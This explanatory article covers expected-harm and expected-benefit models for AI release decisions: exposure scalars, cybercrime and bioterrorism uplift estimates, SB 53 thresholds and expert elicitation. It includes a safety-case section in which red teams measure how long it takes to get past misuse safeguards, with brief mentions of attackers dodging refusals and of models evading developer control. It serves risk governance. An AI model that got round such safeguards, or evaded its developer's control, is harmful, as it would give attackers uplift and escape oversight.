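# Expected-harm and expected-benefit models in AI release decisions

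## What the models are and what question they answer

Expected-harm and expected-benefit models are calculations that estimate, before a decision, how much harm and how much good it would add on average. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have used such estimates for decades. AI companies face a comparable decision each time they finish training a new system, when they have to settle who may use it and on what terms. The same system might help a programmer close a security hole and help a criminal break into a hospital's network, and the calculation is meant to express both effects in one unit so that people can compare them. The field uses the word "model" for both the trained system (an AI model) and the calculation about it (a harm model).

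### Expected harm and expected benefit

Expected harm, usually stated per year, is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its harm. In an invented example, a developer believes that if it releases its AI model to the public, there is a 1% chance each year that the model helps cause an attack costing $2 billion, and a 99% chance that it causes no harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $2 billion + 0.99 × $0, or $20 million a year.

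Expected benefit is the same sum for the good a release would do, including any harm it prevents. If the release has an even chance of saving its users $100 million or only $10 million, the expected benefit is 0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $10 million, or $55 million. For any form of release r, with B for expected benefit and H for expected harm, the comparison is

net value(r) = B(r) − H(r)

which here comes to $35 million a year. A developer who trusted the inputs, and cared about nothing else, would work this out for every form of release and pick the highest.

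The harm in any given year will be either nothing or $2 billion, and using the average means treating that gamble as equal to a certain loss of $20 million. Many people would not treat them as equal, and neither do most regulators, at least where lives are at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a survey of how other industries set limits on risk, found that rules on fatal accidents usually pair several levels of severity with several likelihoods instead of relying on one expected value.

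Standards differ on whether "risk" includes good outcomes. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, restricts it to the probability and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the narrower definition, and Koessler and colleagues use it too. This definition keeps benefits out of H, so B needs its own estimate, and B is harder to estimate than H. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative concluded that developers should weigh benefits alongside risks but cannot yet measure benefits well enough for a proper comparison.

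### The options are more than release or withhold

A developer can let people use an AI model without giving them a copy, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Or it can publish the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, so that anyone can run a copy.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares five such release options for cybercrime risk. It gives each option an exposure scalar, which is a multiplier for the harm relative to public API access. The table also includes the option of not using the model.

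| Release option | What it lets people do | Exposure scalar (Anterola and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can copy the model, retrain it, strip out its safety training and build it into automated tools | 2.00 |
| Public API | Anyone can send requests, while the developer keeps the weights and can watch for abuse | 1.00 |
| Safety-filtered API | Anyone can send requests, but filters block some dangerous ones | 0.45 to 0.60 |
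| Trusted access | Only customers who pass identity checks can send requests | 0.001 to 0.09 |
| Internal use only | Only the developer's own staff can run the model | About 0 |
| No use at all | Nobody runs the model | Not estimated |

The ranges reflect different attackers. Under trusted access the scalar is 0.001 for low-skill criminals, who would rarely get through an identity check, and 0.09 for state-level operators, who can pose as legitimate customers. For filters, the scalar falls from 0.60 for the least skilled attackers to 0.45 for the most skilled, which seems to conflict with the idea that skilled people get round filters more easily. Anterola and colleagues say the scalars are their own priors, without a source, and measuring them would take audits of identity checks, monitoring and the security of the weights.

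Even rough single-number estimates turn the decision into a comparison of net values. In the invented example, suppose that open weights would double the expected harm to $40 million and raise the expected benefit to $70 million, while trusted access would cut the harm to $0.1 million and the benefit to $12 million. The public API then has the highest net value by a small margin, at $35 million, compared with $30 million for open weights and $11.9 million for trusted access.

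A model kept in-house can still cause harm, because staff can misuse it and thieves can steal it. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by writing "about 0" rather than zero. Their estimate covers people misusing the model, so it leaves out harm from a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Google DeepMind's policy on severe risks, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), addresses that case. Once a model is capable enough to get round basic oversight, the company assesses its high-risk internal uses as well as its public ones. California's legislators had the same concern when they passed a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, *California SB 53* (listed in the policy archive AGORA, 2025). It requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

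So B and H are both measured from a baseline where nobody uses the model. Strictly, harm is zero at that baseline only if nobody can steal the weights. Under SB 53, storing a model is among the activities that can create catastrophic risk.

### Harm compared with what?

People commit fraud and break into computers without help from AI, and a developer should not count that harm as an effect of releasing its model. The counterfactual is what would happen without the release. Baseline harm is the harm that would occur without the model's help, and uplift is how much that help increases an attacker's chance of success, number of attempts or damage done.

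One line of the cybercrime estimate by Anterola and colleagues shows the subtraction. For account takeover through phishing they assume 80 million attempts a year, a success rate of 10% and a loss of $10,000 per success, which gives $80 billion of baseline harm. They then suppose that a very capable AI model on a public API adds 20% more attempts, or 16 million, and that 12% of the added attempts succeed. That is another $19.2 billion. Total harm on this line would be $99.2 billion, and the release answers only for the $19.2 billion. (The inputs are again the authors' own, which they fitted so that ten such lines would add up to a published estimate of $500 billion a year for all cybercrime.)

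The increase should also be measured in absolute terms. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Choosing the baseline is harder than subtracting it, and developers have published different ones. For its misuse thresholds, Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A developer can also estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what other available models and tools already pose. Google DeepMind does this later, when it decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If a rival's public model is as capable and has weaker safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

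That reasoning can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad outcome for everyone. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and any one of them would give criminals all the help they can use. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, given the other four, even though the five releases together cause all the harm. Koessler and colleagues warn of a version of this in which every developer behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. SB 53 limits this argument. It excludes risk from information that the public could already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model of the same broad kind. A company can therefore discount information that is already in a textbook, but not information that is available only from a competitor's chatbot.

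### Deaths, dollars and single incidents

Harm from cybercrime is naturally estimated in dollars, and harm from biological attacks in deaths. To add or compare them, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount a large group of people would together pay for a safety improvement that prevents one death among them on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 million (an illustrative figure, not an official one). The conversion is open to dispute, and Anterola and colleagues avoid it where they can, using dollars for cybercrime and casualties for biological risk.

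Much of this literature uses SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk as its standard. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

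Anyone who holds an expected-harm figure up against that $1 billion is comparing unlike things, in two ways.

The statutory figure of $1 billion applies to a single incident, whereas expected harm is normally an annual total. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public API access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026 would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. About 73% of that comes from phishing, email fraud and other high-volume crime, which causes many losses that are each far below $1 billion. Most of it also involves human criminals using the model as an assistant, which the law's cyberattack clause does not cover. They therefore treat $1 billion as an order-of-magnitude reference and do not claim that any single incident would reach the statutory threshold.

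The other mismatch is about probability. SB 53 sets a threshold for how severe an incident must be, but on likelihood it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The attack in the invented example costs $2 billion, twice the statutory threshold of $1 billion. At a 1% annual chance, its expected harm is $20 million a year, one-fiftieth of the threshold. A developer could therefore report an expected harm far below $1 billion while running the kind of risk the legislators had in mind.

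An annual estimate fits a company's business cycle, but it leaves out harm that occurs after the first year. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon, for example, may take several years.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Companies rarely base decisions directly on such totals. Instead, they set thresholds in advance, which can apply to two quite different things.

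A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. According to the survey by Koessler and colleagues, US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent continued safe flight no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a stated amount of damage. A regulator who expects large benefits can set a looser limit, so a threshold can indirectly reflect expected benefit.

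A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or restrictions. One of OpenAI's thresholds is whether a model can automate cyber operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. Such thresholds are appealing because evaluators can test for the capability. But harm also depends on how many attackers there are, whether they can access the model and how well their victims defend themselves, so the same capability can mean very different amounts of risk.

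Most company policies are based on capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists them among the elements that most policies share, and Anterola and colleagues count them in 9 of 12 policies. Google DeepMind's framework also relies primarily on capability thresholds, but its thresholds for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse depend on whether a model gives attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". That wording resembles a risk threshold, though it includes no number. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's threshold for cyber capability without meeting Google DeepMind's threshold for harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

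### Do the numbers help?

People who study these decisions disagree about whether explicit estimates improve them.

The main argument for these models is that they discipline release decisions. A company that has spent heavily on a model has every reason to find its risk acceptable once the results are in, and Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit fixed beforehand makes this harder. Measuring risks in a common unit also shows whether the company's safety work targets the largest harms. Caputo and colleagues add that a quantitative estimate lets the public see how much risk it is being asked to bear, whereas a capability test shows only that a dangerous ability exists. Any developer that releases a model is already making this trade-off, even if it never states how much risk it has accepted.

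One argument against these models is that their inputs are uncertain. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the probabilities come mostly from modelling and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare disasters. Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds, concede that a company could exploit this uncertainty to get the answer it wants and give it a "veneer of plausibility". Caputo and colleagues accept that estimates for some risks are too uncertain to be useful, and would describe scenarios instead. They think cybersecurity risks can be quantified fairly well, but doubt that anyone can yet estimate how severe a loss of human control over AI systems would be.

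In the invented example, changing one input changes which option is best. If the yearly chance of the $2 billion attack is 3% instead of 1%, and the harm under every option is scaled to match, the public API goes from a net gain of $35 million to a net loss of $5 million, and open weights fall to a net loss of $50 million. Trusted access, previously the worst of the three, becomes the best, with a net gain of $11.7 million. A critic will say that nobody can tell 1% from 3% for an event that has never happened, so the calculation only makes a hunch look rigorous. A defender will answer that the developer had the hunch anyway, and that a colleague or regulator can now see which number determines the decision and dispute it.

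## How to build an expected-harm model

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have never happened by breaking each accident into steps, estimating the probability of each step and combining the results. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment, uses two kinds of diagram. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, while an event tree shows what could follow from one failure.

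In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn this into six steps for AI. An analyst chooses scenarios, builds a risk model of each, estimates the risk without AI, picks measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, estimates how much an AI model with given scores on those indicators would raise the risk, and adds up the results. So far they have tested the steps in depth only on cybercrime.

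Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt the same engineering tradition more coarsely. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, their approach multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if it is misused. If the capability certainly exists, the yearly chance of misuse is 1 in 100, and 1 misuse in 10 does harm, the scenario has a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. The analyst then places that probability in a band spanning orders of magnitude instead of reporting a precise figure. Bands suit the available evidence, but they are hard to subtract from a benefit in dollars.

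### Scenarios and the arithmetic of an attack

A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cybercrime, the lists that Murray and colleagues use allow 560 combinations. They drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour those with a track record. Among those, they look for attacks where AI should help most, by making criminals more capable or letting them do more in the same time. This selection is biased towards crimes that have happened before, which they accept because they are looking only twelve months ahead. The bias would be a bigger problem over five years, when the attacker might be an AI agent.

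For each scenario or pathway j, expected harm is

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Murray and colleagues split N again, into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, since AI could tempt more people to try and could also let each of them work faster.

P takes the most work. In an attack chain every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply:

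P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that an attacker who has passed all the earlier stages also passes this one. Multiplying them therefore gives the exact probability of passing every stage, even if success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

Attackers often have more than one way through a stage. If any route will do, and the routes succeed or fail independently, the stage's probability is one minus the chance that they all fail:

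p(stage) = 1 − ∏(1 − p), taken over the routes

Suppose criminal gangs make 1,000 attempts a year on mid-sized companies, and each success costs the victim $1 million. A gang can get into a network by phishing, which works 30% of the time, or through an unpatched software flaw, which works 20% of the time. Once inside, it has a 50% chance of doing the damage. If an analyst models only phishing, the probability that an attempt succeeds is P = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the expected harm is $150 million a year. With both routes, the probability of entry is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so P is 0.22 and the expected harm is $220 million. Modelling only phishing therefore understates the harm by almost a third. It also overstates the value of phishing defences, because a perfect phishing filter would reduce the estimate to zero while the gangs could still do $100 million of damage a year through the software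 flaw.

The rule for alternative routes can also overstate risk, because it treats the routes as independent. A gang that is bad at phishing may also be bad at exploiting software, and if the same gangs failed at both, the probability of entry would stay at 0.3. Murray and colleagues use a separate rule for cases where an attacker who commits to one route cannot use the others, because trying several would risk exposure.

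Analysts have to judge how finely to divide the chain. Small steps are easier for an expert to estimate and easier to match to a test of an AI model. But a detailed chain leaves out routes that the analyst did not think of, and each expert may imagine a different attack at each step. The product of their estimates can then correspond to an attack that could not happen.

### From baseline to added harm

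Next the analyst fills in the numbers for a world without AI help, using historical frequencies, incident reports and case studies. Murray and colleagues checked this step in a way others could copy. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the written reasoning. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer and three planted errors are thin evidence, but the result suggests that an expert can spot a bad estimate in cybersecurity.

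Nobody can directly observe how much a new AI model will help criminals, so the analyst needs measurable proxies, called key risk indicators. Murray and colleagues mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They require that the best models still score well below the maximum, that the research community accepts the benchmark, and that its tasks resemble the stage of the attack in question. In structured rounds of estimation, experts then assume that a particular task is the hardest a model can do, and estimate how likely a gang with full access to that model is to get through the stage. Repeating this for about five tasks of rising difficulty gives a curve that relates test score to the probability of success.

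The added harm is the difference between the two worlds, summed over the pathways:

ΔE[H] = Σⱼ (E[Hⱼ, with AI] − E[Hⱼ, baseline])

Suppose that in the invented case an AI model raises the success rate of phishing from 30% to 50% and the number of attempts from 1,000 to 1,200. Entry now succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, P is 0.3, and expected harm rises from $220 million to $360 million, an increase of $140 million due to the release. The phishing-only analyst's estimate would rise from $150 million to $300 million, an increase of $150 million. Leaving out a route makes the estimate of total risk too low, but in this case it makes the estimate of the AI model's contribution slightly too high, because some gangs that now get in by phishing would have got in through the software flaw anyway.

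The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the total. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range for every input. A computer draws a value for each input from those ranges, calculates the total, and repeats this many times (Monte Carlo simulation), which gives a distribution of possible totals. Murray and colleagues draw all the inputs for one run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's.

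They acknowledge three limitations. Their model treats the number of attackers and the chance of success as unrelated, but more criminals will presumably try an attack once it works more often. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, so the method probably understates risk where a few enormous attacks cause most of the harm. And if testers failed to bring out an AI model's full ability, every input that depends on the test scores would be too low.

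### A worked model of cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues apply a simplified version of this method to an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Their baseline of $500 billion a year comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate covers direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on defence. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion of losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

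They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker. The table adds up the ten kinds of attack for each tier and shows how trusted access would change the result.

| Attackers and typical attacks | Baseline harm a year | Added harm, public API | Exposure scalar, trusted access | Added harm, trusted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill: phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $26 million |
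| Somewhat skilled: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $116 million |
| Skilled: ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion | 0.009 | $162 million |
| Highly skilled: unknown software flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion | 0.045 | $11 million |
| State-level: infrastructure and national-scale attacks | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | 0.090 | $1 million |
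| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

The two least skilled tiers account for $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion. Each entry is the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible, multiplied by their success rate and the loss per success. For ransomware at large firms, Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 attempts a year at baseline, 10% more with AI, a 60% success rate for the extra attempts and a loss of $4 million per success, which gives $12 billion.

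This calculation is narrower than the formula for added harm because it counts only extra attempts. Criminals who were already active could also use the AI model. If their success rates rose to match those of the extra attempts, the three lower tiers alone would add about $164 billion on the same inputs, more than double the published total.

The 60% success rate comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying stage probabilities that an earlier study had collected for ransomware against smaller firms. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They do not resolve the discrepancy, and they use the test result. With 8.4%, the skilled tier would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18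 billion.

The test affects only that tier, though. With those inputs, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in expected harm, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime, for which the calculation uses no test results. The key risk indicator is supposed to tie the estimate to a measured ability, but here it does so for barely a quarter of the total.

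Anterola and colleagues warn against using their parameters, which are all their own priors, in a release decision without independent validation. They give point estimates and leave the Monte Carlo step for later work. Their total also leaves out the harm the AI model could prevent by helping companies patch software or block phishing. They judge that defensive AI is most mature against high-volume crime, which accounts for most of the estimated harm, so the net figure could be much lower. The estimate could also be too low, because they assume that extra attempts grow in proportion to what human criminals already do, and a model that can attack at machine speed might add more than that. Developers have released stronger models since April 2026, so even a perfect estimate for Mythos Preview would be out of date for a release decision today.

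In their Appendix B, Anterola and colleagues split the exposure scalar for release option r and pathway j into five parts:

s(r, j) = A × C × T × D + L

A is the share of attackers who can get access, C is how much of the model's ability they get, T is how much they can use it, D is the chance that nobody detects them, and L is leakage, such as theft of the weights. Under trusted access, A ranges from 0.01 for low-skill criminals to nearly 1 for state-level operators.

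Multiplying the public API figures by the scalars, tier by tier, gives estimated added harm of $135.8 billion for open weights, $39.3 billion for a safety-filtered API and $0.32 billion for trusted access. In this model, access controls also change who does the harm. Skilled criminals attacking large firms cause about a quarter of the added harm under the public API and about half of what remains under trusted access. Anterola and colleagues also work backwards from a harm limit. To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, they calculate that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public API level. Unlike a guessed scalar, this exposure limit is something an auditor can test.

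### Putting safeguards into the model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure part of such a scalar for a hypothetical AI assistant that would be dangerous if it answered every request. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The developer first asks specialists to write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. It then pays a red team, a group of people who try to defeat the safeguards, and records how long each member takes to get useful answers. Constant account bans would disrupt the test, so the developer tells the testers when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have lost. A second red team works out how long a banned user needs to get back in. The developer then plots how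 much time an attacker must spend on evasion for each request the assistant fulfils.

That curve goes into the following formula for risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, which corresponds to N, and D is the damage per success, which corresponds to h. The integral corresponds to P. It averages p(t), the chance of success after spending time t, over f(t), the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep going. The developer calculates R once with no AI assistant and once with the safeguarded one, and the difference is the added harm.

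Safeguards enter as delay. If an attacker makes Q requests per unit of time, and evading safeguards for r requests takes time E(r), then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In words, attackers get just as far as they would have without safeguards, but later, and many will have given up by then.

In an invented example, attackers make ten attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage. Each week of useful work with the assistant requires another week and a half of evasion. Nine in ten attackers give up after 10 weeks, and the rest give up after 25.

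| | Chance of success after 10 weeks | Chance of success after 25 weeks | Average over attackers | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 2% | 5% | 2.3% | $23 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20% | 40% | 22% | $220 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | $65 million |

Someone who spends 25 weeks on the safeguarded assistant gets 10 weeks of useful work from it, and so has the same 20% chance of success as someone who spends 10 weeks on the unsafeguarded one. The assistant adds $197 million a year in expected harm without safeguards and $42 million with them. If unsafeguarded public access has an exposure scalar of 1, the safeguarded version has a scalar of about 0.21. That figure depends heavily on how soon attackers give up. If every attacker were willing to spend 25 weeks, the scalar would be about 0.43 with the same safeguards.

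The developer then argues in the safety case that expected harm stays below a fixed threshold. The supporting claims include that the developer has modelled the only important pathway, that the red team is more capable than the attackers, and that the developer can react in time when someone finds a new way round the safeguards. To support the last claim in Clymer and colleagues' example, the red team keeps testing after release, and the developer commits to correcting any problem within a month. In one simulation, they assume that a method for defeating all the safeguards suddenly becomes public. With their example inputs, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a month is fast enough.

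That margin exists only for harms that take a long time to prepare. The safety case covers novices with less than $30,000 who need weeks of help, and it would fail for an attack that needs only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They concede that some of its assumptions are false, but think a developer can set each one cautiously. One assumption is that attackers will make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. A clever attacker would more likely skip the requests that trigger refusals and look for those answers elsewhere.

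### Biology and automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues set out to model biological weapons attacks as they had modelled cybercrime. They divide an attack into six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. The product rule applies across the stages, and the rule for alternative routes applies within acquisition and delivery. But they put no values on the number of attempts, the overall probability of success or the casualties, so they do not reach an estimate of expected harm.

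Their main reason is that there is nothing to check the values against. If an estimate of phishing losses is wrong, breach reports and victim surveys will eventually show it. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm are all hypothetical. As Murray and colleagues point out, the lack of attacks puts an upper limit on the baseline risk. But it can't be used to estimate how far below that limit the risk lies, or how much AI would change it.

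The other problem is the key risk indicator. AI models already score so high on some tests of biological knowledge that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Those tests also mostly cover ideation, while the hardest stages depend on materials and practical skill. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through ideation and a 1 in a million chance of completing every stage. Perfect help with ideation would only double the overall chance, to 2 in a million. A test of ideation alone is therefore a poor measure of overall risk while the practical stages stay hard. Anterola and colleagues think laboratory automation and AI design tools are already making those stages easier.

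Anthropic's trials comparing people working with and without its models come closest to testing the whole chain. Protocol scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the company published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be noise. Anterola and colleagues conclude that experts must estimate the uplift at each of the practical stages before anyone can set a usable threshold.

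For automated AI research and development, where AI systems do the work of improving AI, they measure the speed of progress instead of expected harm. Automation could make every other risk arrive sooner and with less warning, but there is no attacker to count and no typical pathway to harm. They propose a threshold of at least five times the usual rate of progress for at least three months.

The figure of one year's extra progress comes from company policies. One of OpenAI's thresholds is progress at five times its 2024 speed for several months, and one of Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. If "several months" means three and the doubling lasts a year, both thresholds amount to one year's extra progress: (5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year.

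They then test Mythos Preview on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. The model scored 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 for earlier Claude models. The new rate is 2.7 times the earlier trend, which is not enough to meet the threshold.

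An advantage of a test like this is that outsiders can check it. But it doesn't produce a value for H, so a developer cannot compare the result with a benefit or add it to the cybercrime total. The test is also backward-looking, because the developer made the progress that the index records before the model that breaks the trend existed.

### A number for one kind of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of a biological attack numerically by keeping the question narrow. He considers only lone attackers and groups of up to five people, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. He also starts from a hypothetical test result instead of a real AI model. He asks how much more likely such an epidemic would be if a controlled trial found that AI help let an extra 10% of science and engineering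 graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and if an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could do the laboratory work, the share whom nobody would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. Six subject specialists and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

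| | Without such AI help | With it, before any safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

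Righetti estimates that help from AI adds 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death. If AI also helped people discover new viruses, he thinks the total could reach 50,000 deaths a year.

In his model, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people come from groups he thinks are less likely than trained biologists to try. A test of laboratory skill alone would not measure how likely people are to try.

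Righetti calls the death figures "expected", but they look like medians from his simulation. His central estimates are a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic and 2.5 million deaths if one takes off. Multiplying these gives 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. With AI help, the same calculation gives about 26,000, compared with his 14,000. Expected harm is a mean, which is well above the median when a small chance of an enormous disaster skews the distribution. Using his figure of 12,000 additional deaths a year from AI help in a net-value calculation therefore probably understates the expected harm his model implies.

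The reviewers' similar answers are some reassurance, but less than eleven independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had Righetti's report when they answered. His estimate also doesn't show that Anterola and colleagues were wrong to decline to give one. They wanted a threshold that an auditor could hold several companies to, and a range from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year is too wide for that. Righetti wanted to know whether a particular test result would be cause for alarm, and even the reviewers' lower central figures imply thousands of extra deaths a year, from a scenario that leaves out states and larger terrorist groups.

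## How to elicit the inputs and structure expert discussion

Most of the numbers in these harm models are judgements, partly because criminals don't publish their failure rates and many victims don't report attacks or never notice them. The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial, but trials are expensive and some are impossible. For example, a developer can't recruit a hostile state's best hackers and assign half of them to break into a defence contractor without AI. Developers also want to know about their next AI model, which a trial can't test until it exists.

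The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks experts for probabilities when there have been too few accidents to estimate them from, and people who model AI risk have adopted the practice. Anterola and colleagues used their own priors for the cybercrime inputs to their model, but say a mature version would draw on a structured expert panel. The structure matters because specialists who simply talk the question over may adopt the view of whoever spoke first.

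### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds and see the group's answers and reasons before they revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using AI for such estimates, traces the method to work by Dalkey and Helmer in 1963 and lists anonymous feedback and controlled interaction among its principles. The cybercrime studies below use a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In practice it goes roughly like this:

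1. The organiser splits the question into parts small enough to estimate, such as the chance that a gang already inside a company's network reaches its backups.
2. Every expert gets the same briefing on the scenario, the baseline and what the AI model can do.
3. Working alone, each expert writes down a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the truth lies between those limits. They also give their reasons.
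4. The experts read each other's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator.
5. Each expert revises in private.
6. The organiser combines the final answers mathematically.

Experts use the discussion to clarify ambiguous wording and share evidence. They can still disagree at the end, and nobody presses them to converge.

The evidence for IDEA's discussion phase comes from outside AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Hanea and colleagues as showing that the discussion makes answers more accurate. But researchers can measure accuracy only on questions whose answers they eventually learn, and they may never learn the answers to most questions about AI uplift. Using IDEA for those questions therefore assumes that discussion improves accuracy there too.

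### Combining the answers

Experts asked for a single number tend to give the value they think most likely, which can be far below the average they would expect. One common fix is the PERT distribution, which turns a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b into a mean:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose an expert thinks a successful attack most likely costs $2 million, with limits of $1 million and $21 million. If the most likely value gets four times the weight of each limit, the mean is (1 + 8 + 21) / 6, or $5 million. Suppose she also thinks each gang most likely carries out 2 successful attacks, with limits of 1 and 21, which gives a mean of 5. Multiplying her best guesses gives $4 million of harm per gang, but if the two inputs are independent, multiplying the means gives $25 million. An organiser who collected only best guesses would understate the harm the expert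 expects by a factor of about six.

The method of averaging experts' estimates also matters. If five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is about 2.3%. The median limits the effect of one extreme estimate. But if the organiser thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected-harm calculation should use the mean, even though about 2 percentage points of it come from one expert. It seems best to report both averages and publish that expert's reasons.

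### Finding where two experts disagree

A harm model can help a discussion even when nobody trusts its total, because it splits a vague disagreement into smaller ones. In an invented example, two experts estimate the harm from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Input | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 40% | 40% |
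| Chance of then spreading to the important machines | 2% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 50% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm a year | $8 million | $200 million |

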